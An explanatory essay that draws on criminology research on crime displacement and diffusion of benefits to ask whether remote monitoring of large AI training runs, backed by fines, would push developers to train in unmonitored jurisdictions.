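# Crime displacement and the monitoring of AI computing: does remote detection with fines move illegal activity elsewhere?

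## What crime displacement is and what compute monitoring would watch

Crime displacement happens when enforcement shifts illegal activity to another place, time, method or target instead of stopping it. Police forces have worried about it for decades, because a patrol that only moves burglars two streets over prevents very little crime. The same concern applies to artificial intelligence. The European Union and California place legal duties on companies that train very large AI models, and researchers have proposed checking on such training remotely, through data centre records. Developers facing monitoring backed by fines could comply, carry on and risk the fine, or move the training somewhere unmonitored.

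A small case from England illustrates the last of these. The University of Surrey installed video cameras to watch its car parks, and incidents of theft and vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides and case studies for police. The cameras did not cover one of the four car parks, yet incidents there fell just as much as in the other three. Offenders probably knew about the cameras but not which areas they covered. Had they known, they might have moved to the fourth car park.

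### Displacement and its opposite

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police analysts, lists five kinds of displacement. Suppose a council gates the alleys behind a row of houses so that burglars can't get in at the back. The burglars may move to streets without gates (place), come at a different hour (time), force the front door (method), break into shops instead of homes (target), or take up street robbery (type of offence). Guerette distinguishes these from the arrival of new offenders. If police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the corner, this is replacement, because the first dealer has not moved. The difference will matter for AI. If a firm abandons a large project under monitoring and a foreign rival carries out a similar one, the world ends up with the same number of projects, but the firm has not moved its activity abroad.

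Displacement can also reduce harm, which Guerette calls benign displacement. For example, robbers may turn to petty theft, or a street drug market may move from a residential area to a remote one. Malign displacement increases harm, as when the crime becomes more serious or affects more vulnerable victims. Counting the offences that moved therefore measures only part of displacement's effect.

What happened in the fourth car park is called "diffusion of benefits". Clarke and Weisburd (1994) proposed the term in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* for the spread of an intervention's good effects beyond the places, people, crimes or times it targets. The narrower sense that matters most here is a fall in illegal activity in places that have no enforcement but are near an area that does. Other researchers had already noticed the effect, usually without looking for it, and called it a halo,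 a free bonus or a multiplier.

Clarke and Weisburd trace it to two processes. The first is deterrence, in which offenders overestimate their chance of being caught. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. Some well-publicised arrests and a tour of local schools with one of the camera buses helped. The children knew that cameras existed but could not tell which buses had them. Similarly, annoying phone calls in New Jersey dropped by about 20% after Caller-ID arrived, when only 1 to 2% of customers had the device.

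The second process, discouragement, occurs when a crime takes more effort or brings less reward, even if the risk of arrest stays the same. On one British housing estate, burglars targeted coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, but burglary risk fell across the whole estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

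Both processes depend on what offenders believe. This helps an authority with few cameras, but it helps less when offenders can find out exactly where the cameras are.

### Measuring what moved

A fall from 138 incidents to 65 proves little by itself, because car crime might have been falling everywhere. Researchers therefore count offences before and after the enforcement in three areas. Area A receives the enforcement. Area B, the catchment area, is the untreated zone around A where they look for displacement or diffusion. Area C, the control, is similar to A but out of reach of the enforcement, and it shows what would have happened anyway.

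Bowers and Johnson combined the counts in 2003 into a single figure, the weighted displacement quotient, which Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, applied to a police operation in Camden, New Jersey. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after, it is

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

The denominator measures the change in offences in the enforced area, A, and the numerator measures the change in the neighbouring area, B, both relative to the control area, C. In an invented example, offences in A fall from 100 to 70, offences in B rise from 50 to 56, and offences in C stay at 200. The denominator is 70/200 − 100/200 = −0.15, and the numerator is 56/200 − 50/200 = 0.03. The quotient is −0.2, so displacement cancelled a fifth of the gain. A had 30 fewer offences and B had six more, which means 24 were prevented overall.

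A value of zero means there was neither displacement nor diffusion. At −1, displacement cancelled the whole gain, and below −1 the programme did more harm than good. Positive values indicate diffusion, and above 1 the neighbouring areas gained more than the target did. These readings hold only if enforcement worked in A. If offences there rose relative to the control, the denominator becomes positive and the signs can no longer be interpreted this way.

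The same counts in A and B give a different result if the count in the control area, C, falls from 200 to 160 because crime is dropping by a fifth everywhere. Without the programme, A would have fallen to 80 and B to 40, but B rose to 56. The quotient becomes −1.6, and the programme that seemed to prevent 24 offences has instead added six.

Choosing B is harder than doing the arithmetic. Guerette says it should be a catchment area that offenders could plausibly move to, proportionate in size to A, and free of other interventions. Size matters because six extra offences are easier to detect in an area that usually has 50 than in one that has 1,000. Ratcliffe and Breen point out that drawing a ring around A can be misleading, since a river, a busy road or a gang boundary may stop offenders from crossing into part of it. Offenders may also move somewhere that isn't next to A. Guerette gives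 the example of a street prostitution market that shifts to an existing market in another part of town.

The measure being tested can also affect the control areas. After some London Underground stations got cameras, theft and robbery also fell in nearby stations without them. The evaluators treated this as a coincidence that complicated their comparison, but Clarke and Weisburd suggest it could just as easily have been diffusion, with the cameras also reducing crime at the control stations.

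Displacement can go undetected whichever areas a study measures. If displaced offenders scatter across many places and types of crime, each increase is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Clarke and Weisburd quote the criminologist Ken Pease as saying that, in that case, "even total displacement would be undetectable". The quotient also has no built-in test of whether chance could explain the result. A newer, related measure, the weighted displacement difference, allows one, according to Guerette's slides on the same subject.

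### Training runs, data centres and cloud providers

The AI models that concern regulators here are very large sets of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer feeds the model examples, compares its output with the correct output, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats, often for weeks or months. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

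Work on that scale takes a data centre, a site with thousands of specialised chips wired together and the electricity and cooling to run them. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent computing power remotely from cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market, according to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal study.

People in the field call this computing power "compute". Lu writes that it appeals to regulators because it is measurable, concentrated in the AI supply chain, and tied to the physical infrastructure that large models need. A developer can also estimate the total before the training run starts, so a legal duty can apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But the total doesn't reveal a model's purpose. A dangerous model and a harmless one may take the same amount of compute, so a government would need much more than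 the total to tell them apart.

Cloud providers already have most of the information needed to meter compute use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can use non-confidential information to work out roughly what type of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or the everyday use of a finished model, and how much compute it has used. They propose that providers keep records, verify what customers do, act against violations and keep AI systems secure.

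*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a procedure for the record-keeping. The provider calculates each customer's total computation by multiplying the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed in actual use, the number of chips and the number of seconds. Twice a year it sends the totals, with supporting billing and usage records, to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or to accredited auditors. In an invented example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that, perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290.

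None of this requires reading the customer's data, which providers may be unable to do anyway. The three big providers offer encryption that can shut out even their own staff. Lu thinks US courts would probably accept compulsory reporting of plain usage figures, but argues that forcing providers to build decryption tools would likely violate the First Amendment.

The bigger problem is that one provider's records cover only its own machines, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. They leave out what the same customer rents elsewhere and any chips that a developer owns. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* accepts the point about renting elsewhere and concludes that providers would probably have to pool their information.

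### What the law requires in December 2026

Two laws in force use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish information about those models and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

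Both laws rely on developers to report on themselves. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models and classify a model as risky on its own initiative, and SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns. But neither law makes cloud providers meter their customers' training and send the figures to a regulator, so the system is much more like a tax return that may be audited than a speed camera.

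The United States came closer to camera-style monitoring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to report certain training by foreign customers, and BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced a draft on 29 January 2024. Its know-your-customer rule would have required US providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of them. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. According to Lu, a report would have included the existence of the run and the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

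The draft rule seems to have stalled after its public consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, shows no later step. A second database entry, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but the draft kept part of its legal basis because it also drew on an order from the first Trump administration. A later government could therefore revive it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the 2023 order as having imposed identity checks on providers, but the rule requiring those checks was only proposed.

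California came close to adopting a similar rule. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which became law a year later, doesn't include that requirement.

One rule now in force does depend on who is using a data centre remotely. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that give companies headquartered in China large amounts of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. But it is an export control based on where the customer has its headquarters, and it applies whether or not the customer trains any AI models.

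### From car parks to training runs

Remote monitoring of training runs is therefore still a proposal, and any forecast of displacement has to start from a system that nobody has built. The terms carry over like this:

| | Surrey car parks | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored zone | The three car parks in view of the cameras | Data centres whose operators must report their customers' compute |
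| Unmonitored zone | The fourth car park | Countries and providers without that duty, and chips outside any provider's records |
| Offence | Theft and vandalism | Training above the threshold without meeting the duties that come with it |
| Penalty | Arrest | A fine on the developer, or on a provider that fails to report |

The offence is the hardest part of the comparison to match. Stealing from a car is a crime in every car park, but neither the EU nor California forbids training above its threshold. They penalise developers that fail to meet the requirements that then apply. A developer that moves a training run to a country without such requirements may be breaking no law. But moving the run does not always remove the developer's obligations. The AI Act covers any general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever it was trained, so a developer that wants European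 customers remains bound even if it trains the model outside the area where hardware is monitored.

An offender considers the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught and made to pay. A 10% chance of paying €50 million is an expected fine of €5 million. A developer compares this with the cost of complying and the cost of moving. The cost of moving is whatever the developer would lose by working in an unmonitored place, including any profit it would give up.

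The catchment area also has a different shape for AI computing, because a developer renting by remote access can use a data centre on another continent, whereas burglars mostly stay near streets they know. The likely destinations are wherever enough chips, electricity and willing providers exist, so Guerette's example of a distant prostitution market is a better guide than a ring around the enforced area.

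Counting displaced training runs is harder still. When a burglar moves across town, the new victims call the police, so area B's figures rise even without extra enforcement there. An unreported training run has no victim to alert the authorities. If monitoring stops at A's border, a regulator could see large runs disappear from A without being able to tell whether B had gained any.

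## The case that policing prevents more crime than it moves

When police concentrate on a small area, crime there usually falls, and crime in the surrounding streets is more likely to fall slightly than to rise. Most research since the 1990s contradicts the traditional objection that policing high-crime streets only moves crime elsewhere.

The objection rests on the assumption that offenders will commit a certain number of crimes whatever happens, so blocking one crime leads to another. Criminologists call this the hydraulic view, because crime would behave like water in a closed system. The criminologist Nick Tilley answers it with a thought experiment in which people get rid of every existing security measure. Crime would surely go up, so today's locks and alarms must be preventing some crimes altogether, and the total can't be fixed.

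### Why offenders might stay put

Routine activity theory holds that a crime can happen only when somebody willing to commit it comes across a suitable target and nobody is around who could prevent it. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a drug market on a badly lit corner beside an abandoned building, close to a main road. The road brings customers, the building offers places to hide drugs, and no resident feels responsible for the corner. If the police drive a dealer away, he needs another corner with the same advantages, and most corners don't have them. This helps explain why about half of a city's crime happens in a few small places.

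In rational choice theory, offenders weigh the likely reward against the effort and the risk, usually with little time and poor information. They know the streets around their homes and workplaces, so committing crime in a new area takes more effort and involves more uncertainty. The further an opportunity lies from places they know, the less likely they are to take it, a pattern the criminologist John Eck calls "familiarity decay".

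Offenders' accounts fit this. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the early 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them from committing a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. After a police crackdown in a London park, street prostitutes told another researcher they had stopped working because the obvious alternative area was too far away to be worth it.

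Many crimes also involve little planning. Thefts happen at a busy railway station because many people pass through it, and a few of them steal when they happen to see a chance. If stealing there becomes harder, these people have no particular reason to travel elsewhere to steal.

Offenders may also overestimate how far enforcement reaches, as they seem to have done with the cameras on English buses. Displacement should therefore be smaller where good alternatives are scarce or hard to move to, and where offenders can't tell where enforcement ends.

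### The Jersey City study

Most evaluations of policing have tested for displacement only as an afterthought. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner*, designed a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, mainly to detect it. In their later summary, *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (2010), they wrote that they knew of no earlier study with that main purpose.

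The researchers chose places where displacement would show up if it happened. The streets around each site needed enough crime for a fall to be visible, but not so much that crime moving in from the site would go unnoticed. They ruled out sites with a physical barrier around them. They also preferred crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed that offenders who needed the income would feel pressure to continue.

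The researchers dropped one of the three sites, a burglary hot spot where police had not carried out the programme consistently. Of the remaining two, Cornelison Avenue had concentrated street prostitution. Two full-time officers patrolled the target area, and female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations to arrest clients. A new fence closed off a wooded area that prostitutes had used, and community groups offered the women social services and addiction treatment. The other site, Storms Avenue, had drug dealing and violent crime. A nine-officer narcotics squad worked in an area that previously had two officers, prosecutors fast-tracked cases against 21 repeat violent offenders, and police used building codes to pressure landlords and businesses.

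The researchers drew two catchment areas around each target, one right beside it and another further out. Police gave these areas no extra attention. Officers carried maps of the boundaries and had to justify any arrest they made outside the target.

Twelve trained observers then watched single street blocks for 20 minutes at a time and recorded what they saw. They did this 3,066 times at the prostitution site and 3,063 times at the drug site, in nine monthly rounds before, during and after the police operation. Police records of offences like drug dealing partly reflect where police are looking, and direct observation avoids this problem.

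In the first month on Cornelison Avenue, the average number of prostitution-related events per observation fell from three to one. Adjusted for the citywide trend, prostitution also fell by 63% in the nearer catchment area and by 55% in the further one. On Storms Avenue, visible drug activity fell by 55% in the first month. It also fell in the surrounding streets, by 33% to 80% depending on the area and period, but there was so little of it there to begin with that chance could explain the change. The evidence was firmer for disorder, such as loud disputes and public drinking, which fell by at least 43% in the target area and both catchment areas.

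The team also interviewed 47 people arrested at the prostitution site and 51 arrested at the drug site, and an independent ethnographer spent time with people around Cornelison Avenue. Only three prostitutes (9.7%) and six drug arrestees (11.8%) said that they had moved. Most offenders lived near where they worked. One prostitute said that in an area she knew, she could find help if she needed it. One dealer said, "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf." Dealers were afraid of violence from whoever controlled the next market.

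Offenders adapted in other ways. Some prostitutes arranged to meet clients without going out on the street, and several worked very late at night or very early in the morning. One tried selling drugs instead, but used the drugs herself and fell out with her supplier. Weisburd and colleagues think total crime probably still fell, and point out that the public benefits when prostitution moves indoors. But observers on the pavement couldn't count what happened indoors, so the fall from three events to one probably overstates the fall in prostitution.

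The study has other weaknesses. It covers two small sites in one city, with no comparison sites and only one round of observation before the police arrived. If that month was unusually busy, some of the decline would have happened anyway.

Neighbouring streets may have improved for two reasons. Offenders didn't know where the operation stopped or how long it would last, so they may have overestimated its reach. Police and prosecutors also took a number of offenders off the streets for long periods, and some of them had probably been offending in the catchment areas as well. Fines would not have that second effect, because an offender who pays a fine remains free to offend somewhere else.

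### Four reviews of the evidence

Several reviews have pooled results from many cities. Guerette and Bowers reviewed situational prevention, which uses measures such as gates, locks and better lighting to make crime in a place harder, riskier or less rewarding. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) examined police operations in particular areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) covered programmes in larger areas. Braga and colleagues reviewed hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on very small high-crime places, such as a single building or a few blocks.

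| Measures reviewed | Year | Studies found | Pooled to test for displacement | Result in nearby areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational prevention | 2009 | 102 | 13 studies | Displacement only partial; diffusion slightly more likely |
| Police operations in particular areas | 2011 | 44 | 16 studies | No significant change, but leaning towards diffusion |
| Programmes in larger areas | 2014 | 43 | 20 studies | No significant displacement or diffusion |
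| Hot spots policing | 2019 | 65 | 40 tests | Small but significant diffusion |

Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of the cases where evaluators had looked for it, and signs of diffusion in 27%. But where they had enough data to calculate the weighted displacement quotient, displacement cancelled only part of the gain. Bowers and colleagues found significant falls in crime where police concentrated their efforts and no significant change in neighbouring areas.

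The review of larger areas is the most relevant to monitoring across whole countries, and its result is the least favourable of the four. Crime fell where authorities intervened, but the surrounding areas got no significant benefit. None of its 43 studies was a randomised trial, so the places that received a programme may have differed from those used for comparison.

Hot spots policing has the best evidence. The 65 studies contain 78 separate tests, because some tried more than one approach, and 27 of the studies assigned places to extra policing at random. Police achieved noteworthy reductions in crime in 62 of the 78 tests. Evaluators looked for displacement or diffusion in 46 tests, and Braga and colleagues could pool the results of 40. Of these, 29 leaned towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement. Only one of the 11 was statistically significant, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia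 that still prevented more violent crime than it moved. The review also includes an experiment in Bogotá. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017) interpret its results very differently, as property crime moving to nearby streets. Their statistical objections also apply to many of the earlier studies.

The average effect was 0.132 standard deviations in the hot spots and 0.086 in the direction of diffusion in the areas around them. A standard deviation measures how much crime counts normally vary, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 a small effect.

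Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime*, argue that this scale is misleading for counts of crime because the result depends on the size of the places and the length of the periods compared. They prefer to compare rates of change directly. In an invented example, offences fall from 100 to 80 in hot spots with extra policing, and from 100 to 95 in similar hot spots without it. The first group then has 80/95, or about 84%, of the crime it would otherwise have had, a reduction of 16%. They found the same average reduction across 60 tests, about twice the 8% that the older method implied.

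The benefit may be smaller than it appears. Randomised trials of hot spots policing found an average effect of 0.109, compared with 0.171 in weaker designs. Studies in journals averaged 0.200, while reports, theses and other work outside journals averaged 0.060. Braga and colleagues estimate that correcting for missing studies would lower the overall effect from 0.132 to 0.103, which is still clearly above zero.

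The reviews also share some studies and authors, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Braga ran some of the trials in his own review and acknowledges that it might be uncomfortable for him to report findings that contradict those trials.

The effect of hot spots policing depends on what police do there. Problem-oriented policing tries to remove whatever makes a place attractive for crime, for example by getting a landlord to secure an empty building. Its average effect in the hot spots review was 0.164, compared with 0.108 for programmes that mainly added patrols and arrests. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, 2020) also found that such programmes were more likely to benefit neighbouring areas than to displace crime into them.

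### Newer evaluations

The hot spots review includes nothing published after 2017. Newer work hasn't changed the findings much, though some of it tests for displacement over a wider area. Research published in 2025 compared seven years of violent crime in three large Texas cities, one of which ran a hot spots programme for two years. Violent crime across that city fell substantially relative to the other two. City-wide figures include crime that moves anywhere within the city, whereas a catchment area only counts crime that moves nearby. But because only one city ran the programme, some other change at the same time could explain the fall.

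In Uruguay, a large programme of concentrated patrols reduced robberies in the areas it targeted, and researchers could detect no increase in adjacent ones.

Some programmes prevent little crime, which leaves little that could be displaced. *The effects of community-infused problem-oriented policing in crime hot spots* (Taylor, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 102 hot spots in two US cities to standard patrol or to problem-oriented policing that involved residents. There was no main effect. The favourable averages in the reviews therefore don't guarantee that any particular programme will work.

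### Surveillance cameras

Cameras are the closest thing in policing to the remote monitoring of data centres, since nobody has to be at the scene to detect an offence. They can raise the real chance of getting caught. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says they may also deter offenders by making them believe the risk has gone up, and by bringing more people into an area, which makes it feel riskier still.

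In a 2019 review of 76 camera evaluations, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises, Piza and colleagues found that cameras produced a modest but statistically significant fall in crime. They found displacement in six of 50 studies and diffusion in 15. The Youth Endowment Fund looked for the latest evidence for its *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) and still relied on this review.

The effect of cameras varies widely between settings. An earlier review by Welsh and Farrington covered 41 evaluations and found that cameras cut crime by 16% on average. *Surveillance cameras and crime* attributes most of this to a large fall in car parks, with no significant benefit in the other public settings. Piza and colleagues later found reductions in residential areas too, but the largest and most consistent reductions were still in car parks.

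Car parks suit cameras because a few cameras can cover most of the site, and cameras work better where coverage is high. But in all six car park schemes in the earlier review, the operators had also introduced other measures, such as security guards, better lighting or fencing, so some of the apparent success of remote detection may be due to those measures.

Piza and colleagues also found that camera schemes had larger effects when someone actively monitored the cameras than when monitoring was passive. In Newark, New Jersey, police combined live monitoring with patrols dedicated to responding to what the operators saw. Violent crime fell by 48% and disorder by 49% during the shifts when the scheme was running, according to an evaluation included in Braga and colleagues' review.

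Two Swedish schemes in the same review did less well. Monitored cameras in Malmö had no significant effect on assaults in public, and in Stockholm poor footage hampered police investigations. If the same were true of data centres, compulsory usage reports would deter few developers unless a regulator read them promptly and acted on what it found.

Displacement is also possible when police use detection technology. In Mesa, Arizona, police patrolled roads with a record of car theft, sometimes using automatic number plate readers. The evaluators found signs that disorder and crimes against people had moved to adjacent roads.

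### What the studies could have missed

Researchers who hold that displacement is limited acknowledge gaps in their evidence. Braga and colleagues say that most tests examined only the area immediately around a hot spot. This zone extended one or two blocks in many cities and 50 metres in Peterborough, England. A small zone makes sense if offenders prefer familiar streets, but an offender who moves across town would look the same in the results as one who gave up crime. A wider zone would include more of these moves but make small increases in crime harder to detect.

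Follow-up periods are often short as well. In Jersey City, observers returned to the prostitution site for one round after the operation and to the drug site for two. The foot patrols in Philadelphia lasted 12 weeks. Offenders who need time to find a new location, or to make contacts there, could move after the researchers have left.

Evaluators have paid much less attention to whether crime shifts to a different time, target or method than to whether it moves to a different place. Among the studies of situational prevention that Guerette and Bowers reviewed, only 5% checked for a change of time, and 14% of the checks for displacement looked for a change of target. Yet in Jersey City, offenders changed methods more often than places, and researchers learned this only by interviewing them. As of 2014, only the Jersey City and London park studies had asked offenders how they responded to a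 particular crackdown.

Braga and Weisburd also mention that evaluators usually test extra policing at a limited number of hot spots, and that the benefits might be different if a police force tried to cover every hot spot in its city.

The offenders in these studies were mostly local people committing ordinary street and property crime. Living nearby, knowing the regular customers and fearing a rival's territory all discourage such offenders from moving. Someone who can serve the same customers from a distant location, or pay others to work there, has far fewer of these reasons to stay, and the reviews contain little evidence about such people.

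## The case that profitable crime moves when it is policed

In economists' standard model, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, offenders weigh reward against risk, much as they do in rational choice theory. Extra police on one street raise the risk only on that street, so somebody who steals for a living should move to the next best one. Part of the fall in crime that evaluators report would then be crime that moved somewhere they didn't look.

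*Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) lists four reasons why enforcement in a few places could reduce total crime. Good locations may be scarce, offenders may resist moving, the crime may come from a passing mood or chance, or the extra risk may put people off crime altogether. Criminologists also give the first three. At least one has to be true for total crime to fall, and all four are less likely when the offence is a business.

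### Stopping, staying or moving

Suppose an operator, a person or company, gains G from an illegal activity in a monitored area. The operator gets nothing by stopping, G minus the expected fine F by staying, and G minus the moving cost m by moving to an unmonitored area. The operator will carry on only if G is greater than the smaller of F and m, staying if F is smaller and moving if m is smaller.

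Suppose 100 operators have gains spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the expected fine is 40. If moving costs 25, the 25 operators who gain less than that stop, and the other 75 move because moving is cheaper than risking the fine. If moving costs 60, nobody moves. The 40 operators who gain less than the expected fine stop, and the other 60 stay and risk it. If the expected fine rises to 80 and the cost of moving remains 60, the 60 operators who gain less than 60 stop, and the other 40 move.

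| Expected fine | Cost of moving | Stop | Stay | Move | Fall in the monitored area | Fall overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100% | 25% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% |

The number who stop is always the smaller of F and m, so raising the expected fine above the cost of moving deters no one else. With m at 60, an expected fine of 8,000 deters the same 60 operators as an expected fine of 80. Doubling the expected fine from 40 to 80 stops another 20 operators, but it also drives out 40 who had been staying and paying fines. The authority's revenue from fines falls from about 2,400 to zero.

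Figures from the monitored area alone would be misleading. Activity there falls by 100% in the first case and by 40% in the second, but the second case prevents more activity overall.

The model simplifies by assuming that everyone faces the same costs, knows them exactly and is indifferent to risk. It also assumes that nobody enforces the rules at the destination; an expected fine there would add to m. Finally, it treats gains as fixed, but in a real market prices may rise when some suppliers stop, making the activity more attractive to people elsewhere who were not subject to the original enforcement.

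Criminologists could accept most of this and still expect little displacement, because their evidence suggests that m is high for ordinary street offenders. It was very high for the Jersey City drug dealers who feared violence on another dealer's corner. In a drunken fight, the gain exists only in that bar at that moment, so there is nothing to move. For somebody with undeclared money in a foreign bank, m may be little more than some paperwork. Much of the dispute is therefore an empirical one about the size of m.

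### The Bogotá experiment

In January 2016 a new mayor took office in Bogotá, promising to concentrate police and city services on the worst streets. From 2012 to 2015, 2% of the city's 136,984 street segments (stretches between two intersections) accounted for all its murders and a quarter of its other reported crimes, but patrols spent only about 10% of their time there. The city let Blattman and his colleagues choose by lottery which streets would get more attention.

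The sample had 1,919 street segments. The lottery gave 756 of them extra patrols and 201 better municipal services, such as street-light repairs and rubbish collection, and 75 got both. For eight months, police spent an extra 77 minutes a day on each street chosen for patrols, on top of the usual 92 or so. The city hired no new officers, but each patrol area had about 130 segments and at most two of them got extra patrols, so the other segments lost only about a minute a day each.

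In an experiment this dense, many comparison streets lie close to a policed one, a problem that small studies can mostly ignore. If crime moves onto those comparison streets, the policed streets look better by comparison, and evaluators count displaced crime as success. The researchers therefore compared policed streets with streets more than 250 metres from any policed one, and looked for displacement on the tens of thousands of streets within that distance.

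The direct effects were small. Comparison streets averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months. Extra patrols reduced this by 0.098, or 13%, and municipal services reduced it by 0.133, or 18%, though chance could explain either result. These estimates imply about 101 crimes prevented across all the treated streets. On the 52,095 streets near a policed one, crime rose by 0.017 per street, or about 870 crimes in total. Adding a small estimated rise near the streets that got municipal services brings the increase to 914. The net result is about 813 more crimes, or 2% of the city's total.

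Blattman and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the programme backfired, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more. They are more confident that it didn't cut the city's crime by much. They put the maximum reduction at 2 to 3% in 2019, and at 2% in the journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021).

The central estimate of 914 more crimes on nearby streets is also too big to be displacement alone. At the comparison rate, the 882 treated streets would have had only about 655 reported crimes in total, so the programme could not have displaced more than that. Some of the estimated rise must be chance or have another cause. The direction is uncertain too. When the researchers counted how many policed streets were nearby, instead of only checking whether there was one, the estimate changed sign and was still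 far from significant. The Bogotá results are therefore strong evidence that the programme did not greatly reduce crime across the city, but much weaker evidence about how much crime moved.

Property crime rose by an estimated 990 offences across the city, or 4%, while violent crime fell by 177, or 1%. Homicides and sexual assaults fell by 60, about 5% of the citywide number. None of these changes is statistically significant alone, but a gap this large between property and violent crime would arise by chance only about 7% of the time. The gap fits the economic account, because a thief who finds police on one street still wants money, while two men may not resume a fight around the corner after a patrol breaks it up. The mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights.

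Two details of the programme are relevant to monitoring with fines. First, police made no more arrests on the streets with extra patrols than elsewhere, so any reduction in crime came from deterring offenders, as fines do, rather than from locking them up. Second, the city never announced which streets it had chosen. Uncertainty about where enforcement ends is supposed to spread its benefits to neighbouring streets, but there is no sign that it did so for property crime.

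Combining patrols and services may have worked better. Reported crime fell by 57% on the 75 streets that got both, or by 45.6% in the published version, according to CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, a database of evaluations that criminologists maintain. But the group was small and, by chance in the lottery, started with more crime than the others. The result is statistically significant only with an adjustment for such differences.

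### Car theft and tracking devices in Mexico

Thieves in Bogotá had to work out where the extra patrols were, but car thieves in Mexico knew exactly what to avoid in the case studied by Gonzalez-Navarro (2013). *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* examines Lojack, a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards that is hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the transmitter starts sending a signal, which trackers follow. The company says it recovers 90% of cars within 24 hours of the report, whereas owners in Mexico generally got back 48% of stolen vehicles.

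Under an exclusive deal with the company, Ford installed Lojack free in certain new models from 2001, first in Jalisco and then in three more states. The area included both Mexico City and Guadalajara. Ford dealers advertised this heavily, so a thief could tell which models had the device in those states and that the same models did not have it elsewhere.

Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of thefts from 1999 to 2004, broken down by state, model and year of sale. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, from a base of 42. This displacement offset about 18% of the reduction, and most of it was to nearby states. Theft risk for these models rose by 156% in states within about 320 kilometres, with no clear change further away.

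Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the pattern to the trade in stolen parts. A buyer who needs parts for a Ford Windstar can't use parts from another make, so thieves went to the next state for the same vehicle. This profitable crime moved over long distances, and a catchment area of one or two blocks would have missed the displacement. But most of the prevented thefts did not reappear in the same models elsewhere, which is closer to what criminologists would expect.

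The 18% could be too low, because it leaves out thefts that shifted to other models. In these data, thieves took 3,873 unprotected cars a year in the four Lojack states. If the remaining 97 prevented thefts had all moved to those cars, the increase would have been only 2.5%, and less than half of the estimate's standard error of 236 thefts. Gonzalez-Navarro's central estimate for these cars was a fall of 298 thefts, which was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with both total displacement and a large diffusion of benefits.

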